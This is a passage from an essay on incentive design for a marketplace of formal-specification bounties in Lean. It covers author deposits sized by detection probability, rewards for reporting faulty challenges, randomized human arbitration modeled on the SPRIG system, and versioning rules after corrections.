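With G = 100 and p = 0.25, the author expects to gain 75 and lose a quarter of the deposit, so B must exceed 300. This assumes the platform catches the author in time to stop the gain. If the author keeps the 100 even when caught later, B must exceed G/p, or 400. Delaying payment can therefore reduce the deposit a platform needs.

Honest authors pay as well. The last column below assumes that they get 5% of specifications wrong and that the platform catches their mistakes as often as it catches deliberate gaps:

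| Chance of detection | Deposit must exceed | Honest author's average loss per challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 4.50 |
| 25% | 300 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 100 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 11 | 0.50 |

An honest author who deposits 300 has a 1.25% chance of losing all of it on each challenge. The average loss is only 3.75 per challenge, but the chance of losing at least one deposit over 20 challenges is 22%. An author with ten open challenges would also have 3,000 tied up.

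Honest authors probably lose more than this, because they don't hide their mistakes. If the platform catches 80% of honest mistakes but only 25% of deliberate gaps, their average loss rises to 12 per challenge. If reviewers also wrongly condemn 1% of good specifications, honest authors lose nearly 3 more. A volunteer who earns nothing from a challenge has little reason to accept these terms, but an attacker who expects a large gain might.

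Raising the detection probability p from 25% to 50% cuts the required deposit by two thirds and lowers the honest author's average loss. To estimate p, a platform can slip specifications with known gaps into its review queue and count how many the reviewers catch. The estimate will be too high if real attackers hide their gaps better than the platform does.

The platform also has to guess G. For an author who plans to collect a bounty through an accomplice, the size of the bounty is a reasonable guess. But nobody can reliably estimate the value of certifying faulty payment software or planting a backdoor in a model. A deposit is a poor defence in those cases, so the platform should rely on independent specifications and limits on each contributor.

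Deposits have one advantage over reputation, because an author can't reduce the total by opening more accounts. Ten challenges need ten deposits whether they come from one account or ten. This holds only while each deposit stays locked. The platform shouldn't return the money as soon as somebody solves the challenge, because an accomplice could solve it within minutes.

### Rewards for finding faults

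The platform can use forfeited deposits to pay the people who find faults. Suppose 5% of challenges are faulty, a search finds the fault in a quarter of these, and each search costs $2 in time or computing. Finding one fault then takes 80 searches on average, at a total cost of $160, so people will search only if the reward is higher than $160. A deposit of $300 could cover such a reward.

If authors improve and only 1% of challenges are faulty, the reward would have to exceed $800. A platform with mostly good specifications therefore has to pay some people to review them, even if they find no faults.

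The reward for reporting a faulty challenge must be smaller than the deposit its author loses. Otherwise, an author could post a faulty challenge, report it from a second account, and break even or profit. With a $300 deposit and a $200 reward, an author who tried this would lose $100.

A fault reward smaller than the bounty also gives people a reason to exploit a gap instead of reporting it. Someone who finds that a $1,000 challenge accepts the empty list can report it for $200 or submit the empty-list function for $1,000. The sponsor could pay the full bounty for either a good solution or a proven gap, but then the author must not be able to collect it through an accomplice. This is reasonably safe when the sponsor wrote the specification, because the sponsor would only be collecting their own money.

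Impossible specifications are easier to handle, because a marketplace can pay for disproofs as well as proofs, as Proofgold does. Users of TheoremMarketplace discussed this after finding a misstated bounty. Bailey had posted a theorem stating, in effect, that no polynomial is zero at π, which is false because the polynomial 0 is zero everywhere. The bounty was in play money, but Bailey pointed out that a sponsor using real money would have lost it, because nobody could prove the theorem and the contract gave no way to withdraw the bounty. Damiano Testa then suggested separate rewards for a proof and a disproof. For a coding challenge, the disproof would be a proof that no function meets the specification.

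### Who judges what the author meant?

Carré and colleagues designed SPRIG, a system that settles disputes about proofs without a human judge. Someone who claims to have a proof publishes an outline and puts down a stake. A sceptic can pay to ask for more detail on a step. If the claimant answers in time, they keep the sceptic's payment; if not, they lose their stake. The number of rounds is limited, so a dispute that continues must eventually reach steps that a computer can check.

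Parts of SPRIG would work for specifications. A person who reports a fault could pay a small fee, which the author receives if the report is wrong. This would discourage careless reports and compensate the author for answering them. SPRIG also divides a losing claimant's stake between the sceptic who exposed the problem and the question the claim was meant to answer. A platform could divide a forfeited deposit the same way, between the finder and the solvers whose time the author wasted.

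A person, not a computer, has to make the final decision in a dispute about a specification, because the description must be interpreted. Jireh Loreaux similarly argued in Khoriaty's discussion that a market needs human arbiters because sponsors may have good or bad reasons for refusing to pay for a valid proof.

Each report should name one input and one output, with a proof that the specification accepts or rejects that pair. The platform can then pick a few arbiters at random from members whose identities it has checked. It would show them only the description and ask whether the output is right for that input, without telling them who made the report.

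If they agree that the specification is wrong, the author loses the deposit. If they disagree with each other, the description is probably ambiguous, and the author should have to correct it but should not lose the deposit. The author's later explanation should count for little, since solvers and users had only the description. An author who wants to be able to prove what they meant could commit to a sealed list of examples when posting the challenge. A hostile author could choose misleading examples, but could not change them after seeing the complaint.

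Three arbiters who are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, would reach a wrong majority in 2.8% of cases. Seven would do so in about 0.3%. It makes sense to use three arbiters at first and seven new ones for an appeal, with a fee that the platform returns if the appeal succeeds. The true error rate would be higher, because an ambiguous description can mislead all seven in the same way.

Arbiters would find it hard to tell a deliberate gap from an accidental one, so a rule that spares authors who seem honest would also spare good liars. A fairer concession is to return the deposit to any author who reports a fault before anyone else does and before any money has been paid out. A hostile author could also recover a deposit this way, but would have to give up the gain from exploiting the fault.

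### New versions after a correction

When an author corrects a fault that the arbiters found, the platform should publish the correction as a new version and keep the old one, with a note explaining the fault. Each version needs its own identifier, which covers the description, the specification and the versions of Lean and its libraries. Each solution, vote and approval should apply to only one version. Otherwise, an author could get a faithful specification approved and then add a gap while claiming to fix a typo.

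The new version needs the same tests as a new challenge. The author's first deposit should stay locked until any dispute about the old version is over.

A correction also affects people who are already working on a solution. Suppose a solver has spent a week proving a real sorting function correct when somebody reports that the specification omits the rearrangement clause. The solver did nothing wrong, but the sponsor still lacks the proof they wanted. The platform could reserve the bounty for that solver for a few days while they prove the missing clause, provided they had committed to their solution before the report.

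Sponsors need to be able to withdraw money from a faulty version, an option Bailey lacked on TheoremMarketplace. Withdrawal shouldn't be immediate, because a sponsor could otherwise wait until a solver published a proof, then cancel the bounty and keep the proof. A notice period prevents this if it is longer than the time a solver needs to commit to a finished proof and publish it. On a system as slow as Proofgold, that means more than a day.
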